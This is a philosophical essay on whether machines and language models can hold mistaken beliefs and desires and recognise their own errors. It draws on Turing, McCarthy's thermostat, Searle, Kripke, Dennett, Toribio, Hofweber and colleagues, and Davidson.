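# Can an AI system's beliefs and desires be wrong in the way a person's can?

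## What is the argument that a computer cannot be wrong as a person can?

People hold false beliefs and want things that are bad for them, and they sometimes find this out and change. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a machine could do the same. Some argue that it could not, because a computer does what its design makes it do and so can never find out from within that it has something wrong. They add that anything that can never find this out has no beliefs or desires. On this view, an engineer who says a chess program "thinks" its queen is safe is speaking figuratively. If the queen is in danger, the program does not hold a false belief, just as a stopped clock does not hold a false belief about the time.

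The word "wrong" covers several things here, including having a false belief, noticing the error and correcting it. Suppose a man about to leave the house thinks his keys are in his coat, when they are on the kitchen table. He is already wrong, and would be even if he never checked. If he reaches into the pocket, finds it empty and concludes that he was mistaken, he has noticed his error. He may then drop the idea and try the kitchen, or he may keep patting the same pocket. If he instead forgot about the coat overnight, without noticing his error, the false belief would be gone, but he would not have corrected it.

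So a person can be wrong without noticing, or notice the error and still not change. A *recognised error* is one that its holder sees as an error by a standard the holder applies to itself. *Revision* means changing a belief or desire because of a reason against it. Forgetting, a blow to the head and anything else that merely removes the belief or desire do not count.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

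A *belief* is a state that represents the world as being some way, and it is correct only if the world is that way. A *desire* is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, and it is satisfied if that thing comes about. The standard way to tell them apart comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarizes it, she imagined a shopper filling a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word, but if the detective's list differs from the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket to match hers.

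Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit*. Anscombe was writing about intention, and later writers applied the idea to desire. Like the detective's list, a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is like the shopper's list. The man with the empty pocket should give up his belief about the coat, but he has no reason to stop wanting his keys. He satisfies that desire by walking to the kitchen.

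So a desire is not wrong merely because the world fails to match it. If desires can be wrong at all, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because they aim at something bad or rest on a false belief. An argument about error that treats beliefs and desires together, as this one does, needs an account of what a mistaken desire would be.

### The argument in four steps

The argument has no standard text. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

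1. A computer's design and its inputs fix its states.
2. So a computer cannot recognise from within that one of its states is mistaken, or change the state for that reason.
3. Only a state whose holder can do both of these things is a belief or a desire.
4. So a computer has neither beliefs nor desires.

Few people would dispute step 1 as a description of an ordinary program, provided "inputs" includes any random numbers the program uses. Step 3 is a claim about what belief and desire are, so no discovery about computers could establish it. It has serious defenders where belief is concerned. Donald Davidson held that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be mistaken, and Grace Helton has argued that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in response to counter-evidence.

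The inference in step 2 is weak. Even if a design fixes what a machine does, the machine may still be sensitive to its own errors, because the design might make it check its conclusions and drop the ones that fail. Ruling this out requires a further assumption. It might be that a change that had to happen cannot have happened for a reason, or that when a machine corrects something by design, the correction really belongs to the designer.

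Step 4 also has the odd consequence that whatever looks like a computer's mistake must be a breakdown or somebody else's mistake, because a computer with no beliefs has no false ones. Alan Turing had rejected that view in 1950, pointing out that a machine working perfectly can still draw a false conclusion.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that a machine's achievements belong to whoever instructed it goes back at least to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She was warning readers against exaggerated hopes and did not discuss belief, though she briefly discussed error. She compared astronomers' published calculations of about 295 coefficients in the moon's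 motion and found that 14 differed in sign and only 101 others agreed exactly. She considered slips of calculation a human failing and expected the engine to eliminate them.

Her remark supports step 1 but gives much less support to step 2, and other parts of her notes count against step 2. The engine could switch to different operations whenever a condition specified in advance was met. In her worked example, which computes a series called the Bernoulli numbers, one subtraction yields either zero or a positive number, and the engine stops or continues accordingly. Makers can order a machine to act on the results of its own operations, so a machine that does only what they order can still act on those results.

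A more closely related earlier argument concerns *intentionality*, the philosophical term for the property of being about something, as a belief can be about icebergs. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) sets out a familiar line of thought on which artefacts get this property only from people. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it and use it for that purpose. Its meaning still comes from people if it is put into a computer that answers typed questions. The same apparently holds if the computer is given a goal such as winning at chess, so that some of its states stand for positions on the board.

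The argument's main example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain state, which could be read as "genuine quarter here". Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state, and people naturally call that a mistake. But nothing in the mechanism determines whether it is a quarter detector that errs over slugs or a detector of quarters and slugs that never errs. That depends on the intentions of its designers, owners and users. If the machine were moved to Panama, it would work equally well with certain quarter-balboa coins, which were struck from American quarter stock. The balboa would then be the right coin, and accepting an American quarter would be a mistake, even though the mechanism had not changed.

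This gives step 2 the support it lacked. If the standard that makes a state correct or mistaken is in the users' minds, the machine has no access to it and cannot apply it to itself. But this reasoning makes no use of step 1, since a machine that ran partly on chance would also get its standards from its users. The drinks machine is an easy case because, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, it has no memory of what it has accepted before. They do not endorse the wider conclusion that no artefact could ever have meaning of its own. They call the theme persuasive but "not really an argument", and think it more promising to deny that human meaning is original in the required sense either.

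### What it takes to have a belief

Whether step 3 is plausible depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have given several answers. On the representational account, to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and ready for use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) described this account as probably the dominant one at the time. Jerry Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". The usual comparison is with a spreadsheet. When someone types a 4 into one cell, the computer forms an internal sentence to that effect, and a doubling rule then makes it form another that puts an 8 in the next column. A sentence in someone's head counts as a belief if it plays the right part, for instance if the person can use it to draw relevant inferences and work out how to get what they want.

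Fred Dretske explained representation by function instead. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this leads the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich water that would poison them. The magnets' function is to indicate where the safe water is. Dretske doubted that a bacterium has beliefs. He suggested that believing takes an array of related systems of this kind, but did not say how rich the array must be.

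A dispositional account explains belief by what the believer tends to do. Someone who believes that it will rain tends to agree when others predict rain, plan on rain, accept what follows from it, and show surprise if it stays dry. But each of these tendencies depends on other mental states. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas work. Some beliefs hardly show in behavior at all, such as a Muscovite's belief in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong. Some dispositionalists therefore count private tendencies too, such as feeling surprise or saying something silently to oneself.

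On the third account, beliefs are what an interpreter ascribes to a system, meaning what the interpreter says it believes, in order to make sense of its behaviour. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics, as when we predict a diver's path through the air. In the *design stance*, we use what a thing is for, as when we predict from the function of hearts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. In the *intentional stance*, we ascribe beliefs and desires to someone and predict that she will act rationally on them. Physics would be little help in predicting that a neighbour will board up her windows and stock up on food, but the prediction is easy if we ascribe to her the belief that a hurricane is coming. For Dennett, having beliefs just is behaving in patterns that the intentional stance captures and the other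 two miss. He accepted that a good enough chess machine would therefore have beliefs, for example that its opponent will not give up a rook for a pawn.

None of these accounts requires the ability to recognise one's own errors. The dispositional account comes nearest, because it includes surprise at finding a belief false, but only as one tendency among several. The intentional stance presupposes a roughly rational subject, and anyone using it would soon fail to predict a system whose supposed beliefs never responded to evidence. It therefore requires states that change sensibly, but not a subject that takes itself to have been mistaken. Anyone who accepts step 3 must defend it on other grounds.

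### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", started the best-known dispute over how little is needed to ascribe beliefs to something. The dispute concerns a thermostat. McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair it.

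McCarthy addressed step 1 of the argument directly. A program's structure determines what it will do in any environment, and with the complete listing we could in principle find this out by simulation, without mentioning belief. He thought there were good reasons to mention it anyway. We usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs can also yield general conclusions about the program that no finite number of simulations would. And a programmer can often trace a fault by diagnosing it as a false belief, then look into the code only far enough to see how the program represents that belief and what produced it. In this last case, a program whose behaviour is fully determined is still treated as having false beliefs, but the programmer notices and corrects them.

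McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to thermostats to understand them, and that he was defending the idea partly to provoke.

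McCarthy did set limits on ascribing beliefs to machines. The beliefs should be coherent, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain the machine's behaviour as a rational pursuit of its goals. An ascription that explains the same behaviour with fewer beliefs is better, so there is no reason to ascribe any to a stone. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, even though a car is more complicated than a thermostat, so complexity is not the test.

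In *Can Computers Think?*, the philosopher John Searle recalled that when he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed three. Searle admired the courage of the answer but thought the view preposterous. He had already argued in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this must be false. Real beliefs, he said, have a direction of fit, and people can hold them strongly or weakly, nervously or dogmatically. If thermostats have them too, he argued, then minds are everywhere, and a science of the mind cannot distinguish things that have minds from things that do not.

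McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to telephones and light switches. He ascribed beliefs to a system only when that was the best way to express what was known about it, as it sometimes is for thermostats. For example, a child who is told that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot will correctly understand what will happen. He added that thermostats have roughly the same place in a theory of belief as 0 and 1 have in the number system. Nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a theory that left out those cases would be worse.

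That answers the charge that minds would be everywhere, but it does not answer Searle's deeper complaint that a thing cannot have a mind just because an observer finds it useful to treat it as having one. He argued that a program, by definition, operates on symbols according to their shape, and that shape alone never gives a symbol meaning. He imagined himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that his answers pass for a native speaker's, while he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks. Searle insisted that no advance in technology could change this.

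If Searle is right, step 4 is true and steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary. A program that corrected all its errors would still be manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. The argument from error needs separate support, and someone could refute it completely without refuting Searle's argument.

The candle example illustrates that separate argument. On McCarthy's ascription, the fooled thermostat is wrong, because it believes that the room is too hot when it is not. If the candle is taken away, the thermostat's state changes, but only because the sensor cools. The thermostat never registers a mistake, and no reason against the old belief plays any part in the change. McCarthy saw this gap himself. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered whether one of the thermostats had a mistaken belief, but the cause was a stuck valve. The system had tried to shut off the hot water and failed,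 and nothing in it represented the failure. He wanted a better system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they had not. He also observed that the machines of his day rarely had beliefs about beliefs, and that programs that reason about what they do not know would need them.

### How a language model works

The question now arises most often about language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next fragment is, using a very large set of numbers called its *weights*. *Training* sets the weights through an automatic procedure that shows the model enormous quantities of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. Further training adjusts them to favour answers that people or automatic checks have rated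 highly. During ordinary use the weights stay fixed while the *context*, the text that the model has received or produced in the current session, varies. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the context and computes the next one from the longer text, so any earlier text in the context can influence what follows.

Step 1 still holds for a language model, because its weights, its context and any random numbers used in picking fragments together determine its output. Lovelace's remark fits less well. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but nobody typed in that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody knew how to write down the weights that lead a model to say so. "Correcting" a language model can also mean two different things. The model may produce a retraction a few lines after a false sentence in its context, with no change to its weights, or further training may change the weights.

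## Can a machine be mistaken, or can it only break?

According to the argument from error, a computer that gives a wrong answer has either broken down or passed on somebody else's mistake. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered a similar objection, that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought the objection confused two kinds of mistake. In an *error of functioning*, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. In an *error of conclusion*, the machine produces a false statement, which it may do without any such fault. It might repeatedly type "0 = 1", or it might draw general conclusions from evidence, as scientists do, and any method for doing that will occasionally lead to a false one.

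Suppose a program forecasts rain whenever rain followed similar conditions more often than not in the past. Some of its forecasts will be false even though no part of the machine has failed. The programmers need not have made a mistake either, because the records may not support any better method. This counts against the idea that a machine's mistake must be somebody else's.

The rain program's forecast was false even though the program had no hardware problem and no bug. Two recent papers on computing seem to challenge the idea that a machine can be mistaken without being broken, but their claims are about malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that a program cannot fail to do its job in the way a pump can, though it can have unwanted side effects. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, holds that what people call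 a miscomputation is always a hardware problem or a programming error.

Turing held that a machine can make an error of conclusion only if its output has a meaning. If a machine types "0 = 1", the output is false because people use those marks to write equations. If "=" meant "is less than", the same output would be true. So whether a machine has made a mistake depends on what its output means, and something has to determine that meaning.

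### What counts as a breakdown

The philosopher and logician Saul Kripke argued that errors of functioning raise this difficulty too, even though an engineer can open the machine and look for the fault. His argument grew out of a puzzle about people, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. He claims she has always meant *quus*, a rule that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules. The suggestion is wild, but anyone who calls 5 a mistake is assuming that she meant addition, and the sceptic asks which fact about her makes that true.

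Kripke's book presented this puzzle as part of his reading of Wittgenstein, but in a 1984 lecture he spoke for himself and applied similar reasoning to machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, roughly the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which different kinds of hardware can run. Suppose a machine prints 5 for 68 plus 57. It is broken if we consider it an adding machine, but it is working correctly if we consider it a machine for computing quus, in which case it would have been broken if it had printed 125. Inspecting the mechanism does not settle whether the machine is broken. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that, relative to a sufficiently eccentric program, a machine with a stuck gear may be doing just what it should, while one whose gears turn freely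 may be faulty.

On Kripke's view, "this machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete until we add "as an implementation of such and such a program". We can use physics to determine whether a machine departs from a given program, but not to determine which program to judge it by. We rarely notice this because somebody designed the machine and intended it to add. If a similar object fell from the sky, there would be no designer's intention to settle which program applied.

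A natural reply is to ask what the machine would do if nothing went wrong. Every real machine wears out or runs out of memory, so none can add every pair of numbers, but an ideal version could. Kripke answered that saying "nothing went wrong" already assumes which program the machine is supposed to run. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, a reply to him, claims that the usual account of physical computation avoids this circularity. Any such reply has to say which operating conditions are normal without relying on what the machine is for.

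Burgess mentions another way out, developed by followers of the philosopher David Lewis. Some functions may be more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them, so a machine that roughly adds would count as adding. Burgess can respond only with disbelief. Even if this works against quus, which is an obviously contrived rule, it helps little when the competing standards are equally ordinary, as they are for a machine that takes coins.

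### The vending machine in Panama

When Dennett's drinks machine moves to Panama, it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas and reject American quarters. Dennett also asks exactly when this change happens. After ten years in the United States, the machine receives a quarter-balboa from its first Panamanian customer. Has it correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or has it mistaken the coin for an American quarter?

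Dennett thinks that whether the machine is correct to accept its first balboa depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it would detect balboas, then detecting them is now its function and the first acceptance is correct, even if the new owner forgot to reset a counter that still shows the 1,435,792 coins it took in America. If the machine arrived through a shipping error, the first acceptance means nothing, although the machine may soon acquire the new function when somebody sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

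Few of Dennett's opponents would object to any of this, since they think a vending machine makes "mistakes" only in a manner of speaking. They disagree with him about people. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. He is then moved to a planet where the local animals, schmorses, look exactly like horses but belong to a different species. When Jones sees a schmorse, these philosophers say, he has either the false belief that it is a horse or the true belief that it is a schmorse. It may be hard to find out which, but on their view the answer does not depend on anyone's interpretation. They think Jones has *original intentionality*, meaning that his thoughts are about things and do not get this property from anyone's purposes.

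Dennett denies that anybody has meaning that isn't borrowed, and he argues for this with a story about a robot. A man who wants to see the 25th century hibernates in a capsule inside a robot built to keep him alive until 2401. He cannot steer it while he sleeps, so it must find energy, avoid dangers, make plans and deal with rival robots. All its purposes still derive from his. Anyone who says that the vending machine has only borrowed meaning should therefore say the same of the robot, however clever it is. Dennett thinks that our relation to our genes is much like the robot's relation to the sleeper, because natural selection shaped our bodies and brains through earlier versions that helped to pass on genes. So if having a borrowed purpose rules out genuine error, people cannot be genuinely mistaken either.

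Burgess raises an objection to this in his discussion of Kripke. An engineer designed the artificial heart to pump blood, but if natural hearts evolved, nobody designed them for anything. On his view, we can say that natural hearts pump blood and that animals with good circulation leave more offspring, but not that pumping blood is what hearts are for. Dennett would reply that hearts were selected because they circulate blood, not because they beat in a pleasant rhythm, so a heart that beats without circulating blood has failed. He admits that such a standard can be vague. Where the history of selection supports two descriptions of a function equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right, and he says the same about what our thoughts mean.

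His comparison convincingly shows, however we settle the rest, that a thing can fall short of a standard applied from outside. A vending machine that accepts a fake coin has got something wrong by its owner's standard, though nothing inside it registers the error. Section 1's argument that machines get their standards from us is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that they can recognise errors than to the claim that they can make them.

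### A horse in the dark

A standard also has to be definite enough to make some states false. Suppose a man sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow". Under those conditions, horses cause that thought as reliably as cows do. If a thought is simply about whatever causes it, his thought is about cows-or-horses-in-the-dark, and it is true. We can explain away any apparent error by widening the thought's content until it covers the awkward case. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because the wider content contains an "or". Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, describes the task as distinguishing someone who uses a word mistakenly from someone who uses it correctly with a different meaning.

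Dretske hoped that learning would solve the problem. While a creature learns, one of its states comes to indicate cows, and anything else that triggers the state afterwards causes an error. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the point at which learning ends and a wrong trigger becomes an error. He proposed instead that one causal link depends on the other. Horses in the dark make the man think "cow" only because cows do, whereas cows would make him think it even if no horse ever had. Dennett replied that this assumes the man's thought means *cow*, when it might mean *cow or something that looks like one*.

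The biological answer appeals to function. A frog will snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. We could describe the signal from its eye as meaning "small dark moving thing", which is true of the pellet, or "fly", which is false. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose theory Toribio summarises, decides such cases by asking what had to be true for the signal to do its job. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things left more offspring because those things were usually flies, which are food. So the signal means something like "fly", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

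Dennett adds a case in which mistakes are part of a good design. Many animals, from fish to humans, have dedicated wiring that responds to patterns with vertical symmetry. In nature, such a pattern is most often another animal facing the viewer, so the wiring works as a quick, simple alarm for "someone is looking at you". It also goes off for harmless symmetrical objects, and those alarms are false even if a fish could have no better detector with the same resources.

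### Toribio's three grades of error

A *malfunction* is a system's failure to work as its design or history of selection requires. A *misrepresentation* is a state that represents the world falsely, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. John Haugeland doubted that the two could be distinguished in biological terms. He imagined birds that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most yellow ones in their environment are poisonous and most others are safe. A healthy bird, in good light, turns down a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, since the bird reacted to the butterfly's yellow color as normal birds of its kind do.

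Toribio thinks the bird was wrong. Its species uses yellow as a sign of poison when looking for food, and this time the sign was misleading. She compares the bird to a person who leaves the house and falls because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. Nothing is wrong with the person's eyes or brain, but the person has still misrepresented the steps. If the person had seen all twelve and fallen because of arthritis, there would have been a malfunction but no misrepresentation. A sudden neural accident that caused double vision would have produced both.

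The disagreement is about what the bird's mechanism is for. The bird succeeded if the mechanism is for avoiding yellow butterflies, but failed if it is for avoiding poisonous ones. The history supports Toribio's view, because the mechanism helped the birds' ancestors only where yellow butterflies were poisonous. Where they were harmless, avoiding them would only have meant less food.

Toribio partly agrees with Haugeland, however. She calls mistakes like the bird's *mindless misrepresentation* and contrasts them with *cognitive error*, for which we can hold somebody responsible. Her example is Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he says that St. Louis is larger than London. If we asked for his reasons, he could see where he went wrong. We can say that Joe, unlike the bird,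 should have done better. The bird is wrong because it has failed at the task of feeding itself, whereas Joe's statement would be false even if he never had any dealings with these cities. Toribio concludes that biological theories can explain the bird's kind of error but not Joe's, and she calls explaining Joe's the hard problem of normativity.

Her third grade is less clear than the other two, as one of her own legal examples shows. A Sudanese man, Ngok Keir, heard noises among the crops outside his house, believed that a marauding monkey was about to attack him, and threw his fish spear, killing a woman who was harvesting grain. The court acquitted him because monkeys did come to those fields and his mistake was reasonable. Toribio treats this as the legal parallel of mindless misrepresentation, since Keir was not to blame. But his error was not mindless, because he had a reason for his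 false belief and would presumably have dropped it at once if he had seen the woman. In that respect he is like Joe and unlike the bird. It seems better to say that cognitive errors are those for which the holder has reasons and could be asked about them, and to treat blame separately. Otherwise most sensible false beliefs, such as the belief that one's keys are in one's coat, would fall into the same class as a bird's reflex.

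With that change, the three grades apply easily to McCarthy's thermostat. If its sensor jams, it malfunctions. If the sensor works but somebody has put a lamp beside it, the lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat turns the heating off, and the room gets cold. Nothing has broken, yet the thermostat is in its "too hot" state in a cold room.

Someone could object that the state is about the air around the sensor, which is hot. This is the disjunction problem again, and the answer depends on what people use the thermostat for. They install thermostats to keep rooms comfortable, so the state is false. If the owner had installed it to detect an overheating lamp, the same state would be correct. The thermostat can therefore misrepresent mindlessly, by a standard its owner sets. It cannot make a cognitive error, because it has no reasons that anyone could ask for. Searle would add that it has no beliefs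 at all, but even if he is right, it has still failed to keep the room warm.

### By what standard does a language model err?

A thermostat is built for one job, but the makers of a language model want several things from it, and its first stage of training aims only at predicting text. Suppose many texts repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and few correct it. A model trained on them will give the myth a high probability when a sentence leads up to it. The model predicts successfully what people write, but the resulting sentence is false, so the program commits what Turing called an error of conclusion because it does its task well.

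Haugeland had raised a similar worry about theories that take the standard of correctness from a community. A claim that everyone in a community makes can be proper by the community's standards and still be untrue.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue from this gap that some language models have no beliefs while others may. They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and say that such a state is a belief if truth is its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant isn't mistaken merely because he isn't one, but he is mistaken if he believes it, even if the belief gives him useful confidence in the kitchen.

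They argue that training on text alone gives a model's states a different standard. The states work as they should if they help the model assign the right probabilities to the next fragment of text. The model may build an internal picture of the world because that helps it predict, but if a simpler, inaccurate picture would predict the text better, the inaccuracy would not be a defect. The norms of rationality do not apply to a model with only this training, so it is *arational*, like a toaster. A person who contradicts herself is *irrational* because she breaks norms that do apply to her.

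Later training can change the standard. If people rate a model's answers and reward the truthful ones, training preserves states partly because they contribute to truthful answers, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think a suitable connection to a camera could have a similar effect. So could training on text selected for its truth, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

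Their main concern is with *coherence norms*, requirements on how beliefs fit together. The simplest is not to believe both a claim and its negation. People learn about a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should not contain any either. A model learns from text that is full of contradictions, and if its only task is to match that text, then it arguably ought to be incoherent. Once the standard is truth, the model should avoid contradictions, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

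They make a parallel case for *credences*, or strengths of belief. To measure a model's credence in a claim, one asks it whether the claim is true and looks at the probabilities of its possible answers. The credence is *A* / (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes and *D* is the total for all the ways of saying no. A model that gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasive answers has a credence of 0.75.

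This definition doesn't guarantee that the credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1, as the laws of probability require. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.6. We can measure their inaccuracy by adding up their squared distances from the truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. If the claim is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If it is false, the score is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have scored 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that credences that break the laws of probability always have a rival that is more accurate whatever the world is like. Credences that obey the laws have no such rival. Breaking the laws is therefore a defect in a system whose standard is truth, but the proof doesn't show that it is a defect in a system whose only standard is the training text.

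### Does training for truth supply the standard?

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they believe the myth about the Great Wall, they will reward it. The history of rewards therefore fits both "true" and "true according to the raters", much as the same causes fit both "cow" and "cow or horse in the dark". Millikan's approach offers a possible answer. If the developers wanted true answers, and the ratings served that purpose because the raters were mostly right, then truth helps to explain why those ratings shaped the model. By that standard, an answer rewarded by mistake would still be false.

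But raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so truth may have had little influence on a given state. The paper's conclusion treats models trained on human ratings as models trained for truthfulness. Its argument supports only the claim that such training can make truth a standard if truthfulness is among the things it rewards.

The argument against purely text-trained models may also rule out too much. Truth is only a means for them, because it matters only where it helps prediction. But truth was arguably only a means in human evolution too, since natural selection favours whatever helps a creature leave offspring. If this means that truth isn't the standard for the models' states, it threatens the same conclusion about ours. And if a standard can come from the conditions in which a state was useful, some states of a text-trained model might have truth as their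 standard after all. When a model predicts the next move in records of real chess games, an accurate representation of the board should help it, and an inaccurate one should usually hurt. The Great Wall example is different, because there representing the falsehood helps the model predict the text. So Hofweber and colleagues have good reason to deny that truth is the standard for every state of such a model, but not enough to conclude that it is the standard for none.

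Their view also has the surprising consequence that one model may have beliefs while another has none, even though every weight and every output is the same. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same true texts, but one chose the texts because they were true and the other because they were cheap. On this account, only the first model could have beliefs. Dennett could accept this, since he already thinks that the meaning of a vending machine's state can change without any change in the machine. Anyone who thinks that having a belief depends only on what happens inside the believer will see it as a reason to reject the account.

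Whether the norms affect actual models is a further question. If a model that has been through both kinds of training contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or faithfully reproducing incoherent text, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence researchers can control. They report from related work that models' probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in the text, and they take this largely as evidence that the norms are effective. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because a model that only copied its data would show the same pattern. It would be stronger if training for truthfulness made a model more coherent than the text it had learned from.

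These difficulties don't depend on whether a model notices its errors. If truth is the standard for one of its states and that state is false, the state is wrong whether or not the model notices. The same is true of people, even at Toribio's highest grade. Joe was wrong about St. Louis as soon as he spoke, and would have stayed wrong if nobody had asked him why he thought so. His noticing didn't make the statement an error, because it had to be an error already for him to notice it.

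Unlike the thermostat, Joe can find out that he is wrong. Haugeland tied this sort of ability to taking responsibility for what one says. Step 3 of the argument may be right that only a creature with this ability can hold beliefs, but that would have to follow from what a belief is, because a thing can be wrong without being able to find out.

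## Must a believer understand that it could be wrong?

Donald Davidson thought that, because of what a belief is, a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that a rational creature must have *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that it is raining, wanting it to stop, or being ashamed of having lost an umbrella. These attitudes can be very confused or badly founded. An ordinary adult has them, but a snail or a week-old baby does not. Davidson thought a creature could have none of these attitudes, including desires, without understanding that beliefs can be false.

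His test case came from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm held that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

Davidson had two doubts about whether a dog can believe that a cat went up an oak. First, if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, a person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. Second, a creature can't believe something about a tree without believing many other things, such as that trees grow and need water, and we have no idea how to find out whether a dog believes them. Davidson admitted that these doubts prove little, since they suggest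 only that there can't be much thought without language.

Davidson also admitted that ascribing beliefs to dogs works, and that we have no better way of predicting what they will do, but he didn't think this made the ascriptions true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. She would be justified in saying so but wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. This sounds like the thought behind step 2 of the argument from error, that whatever a machine achieves is really its maker's doing. But Davidson also thought the missile had no desires because it isn't capable of the rich range of behaviour that thinking requires.

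### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's main argument begins with a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised. Davidson distinguishes this from being startled, since a loud bang might startle someone who had no expectations about noise. Surprise also requires more than a change of belief. The man has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so he must come to believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.

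The full argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can have one belief without a large stock of others.
2. Anything with such a stock of beliefs can be surprised about some things.
3. Being surprised in this way involves believing that an earlier belief was false.
4. Nobody can believe that without the concept of belief.
5. So every believer has the concept of belief.

According to Davidson, someone who has the concept of belief understands that what they believe may or may not match how things are. He calls this the concept of objective truth. He does not claim that people are always thinking about their beliefs. The man may not have thought about the coin, or his belief that it was there, until he emptied his pocket.

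The weak point in Davidson's argument is the claim that a believer must be open to surprise. He supports it by saying that if he believes he has a coin in his pocket, something might happen that would change his mind. That is plausible, but he himself says that surprise takes "a further step" beyond a change of mind. We can imagine a creature that drops its belief about the coin when it sees the empty pocket, forms a new belief, and always revises its beliefs this way without ever having a thought about beliefs. Davidson needs a reason why no such creature could exist, and the coin example doesn't provide one.

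If the argument did succeed, it would show that a believer must be able to recognise some of its errors, which supports only part of step 3. It would not show that computers can't do this, and Davidson expressly declined to say whether anything other than their origin keeps computers from being rational.

### Why Davidson thought it takes two

Davidson also argued that only a creature with a language can have the concept of belief. He drew an analogy with judging distance. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell in which direction an object lay, but he would need to take bearings from two places to work out how far away it was. He thought that the idea of how things really are similarly requires two creatures to respond to the same object and talk to each other about it. He called this *triangulation*.

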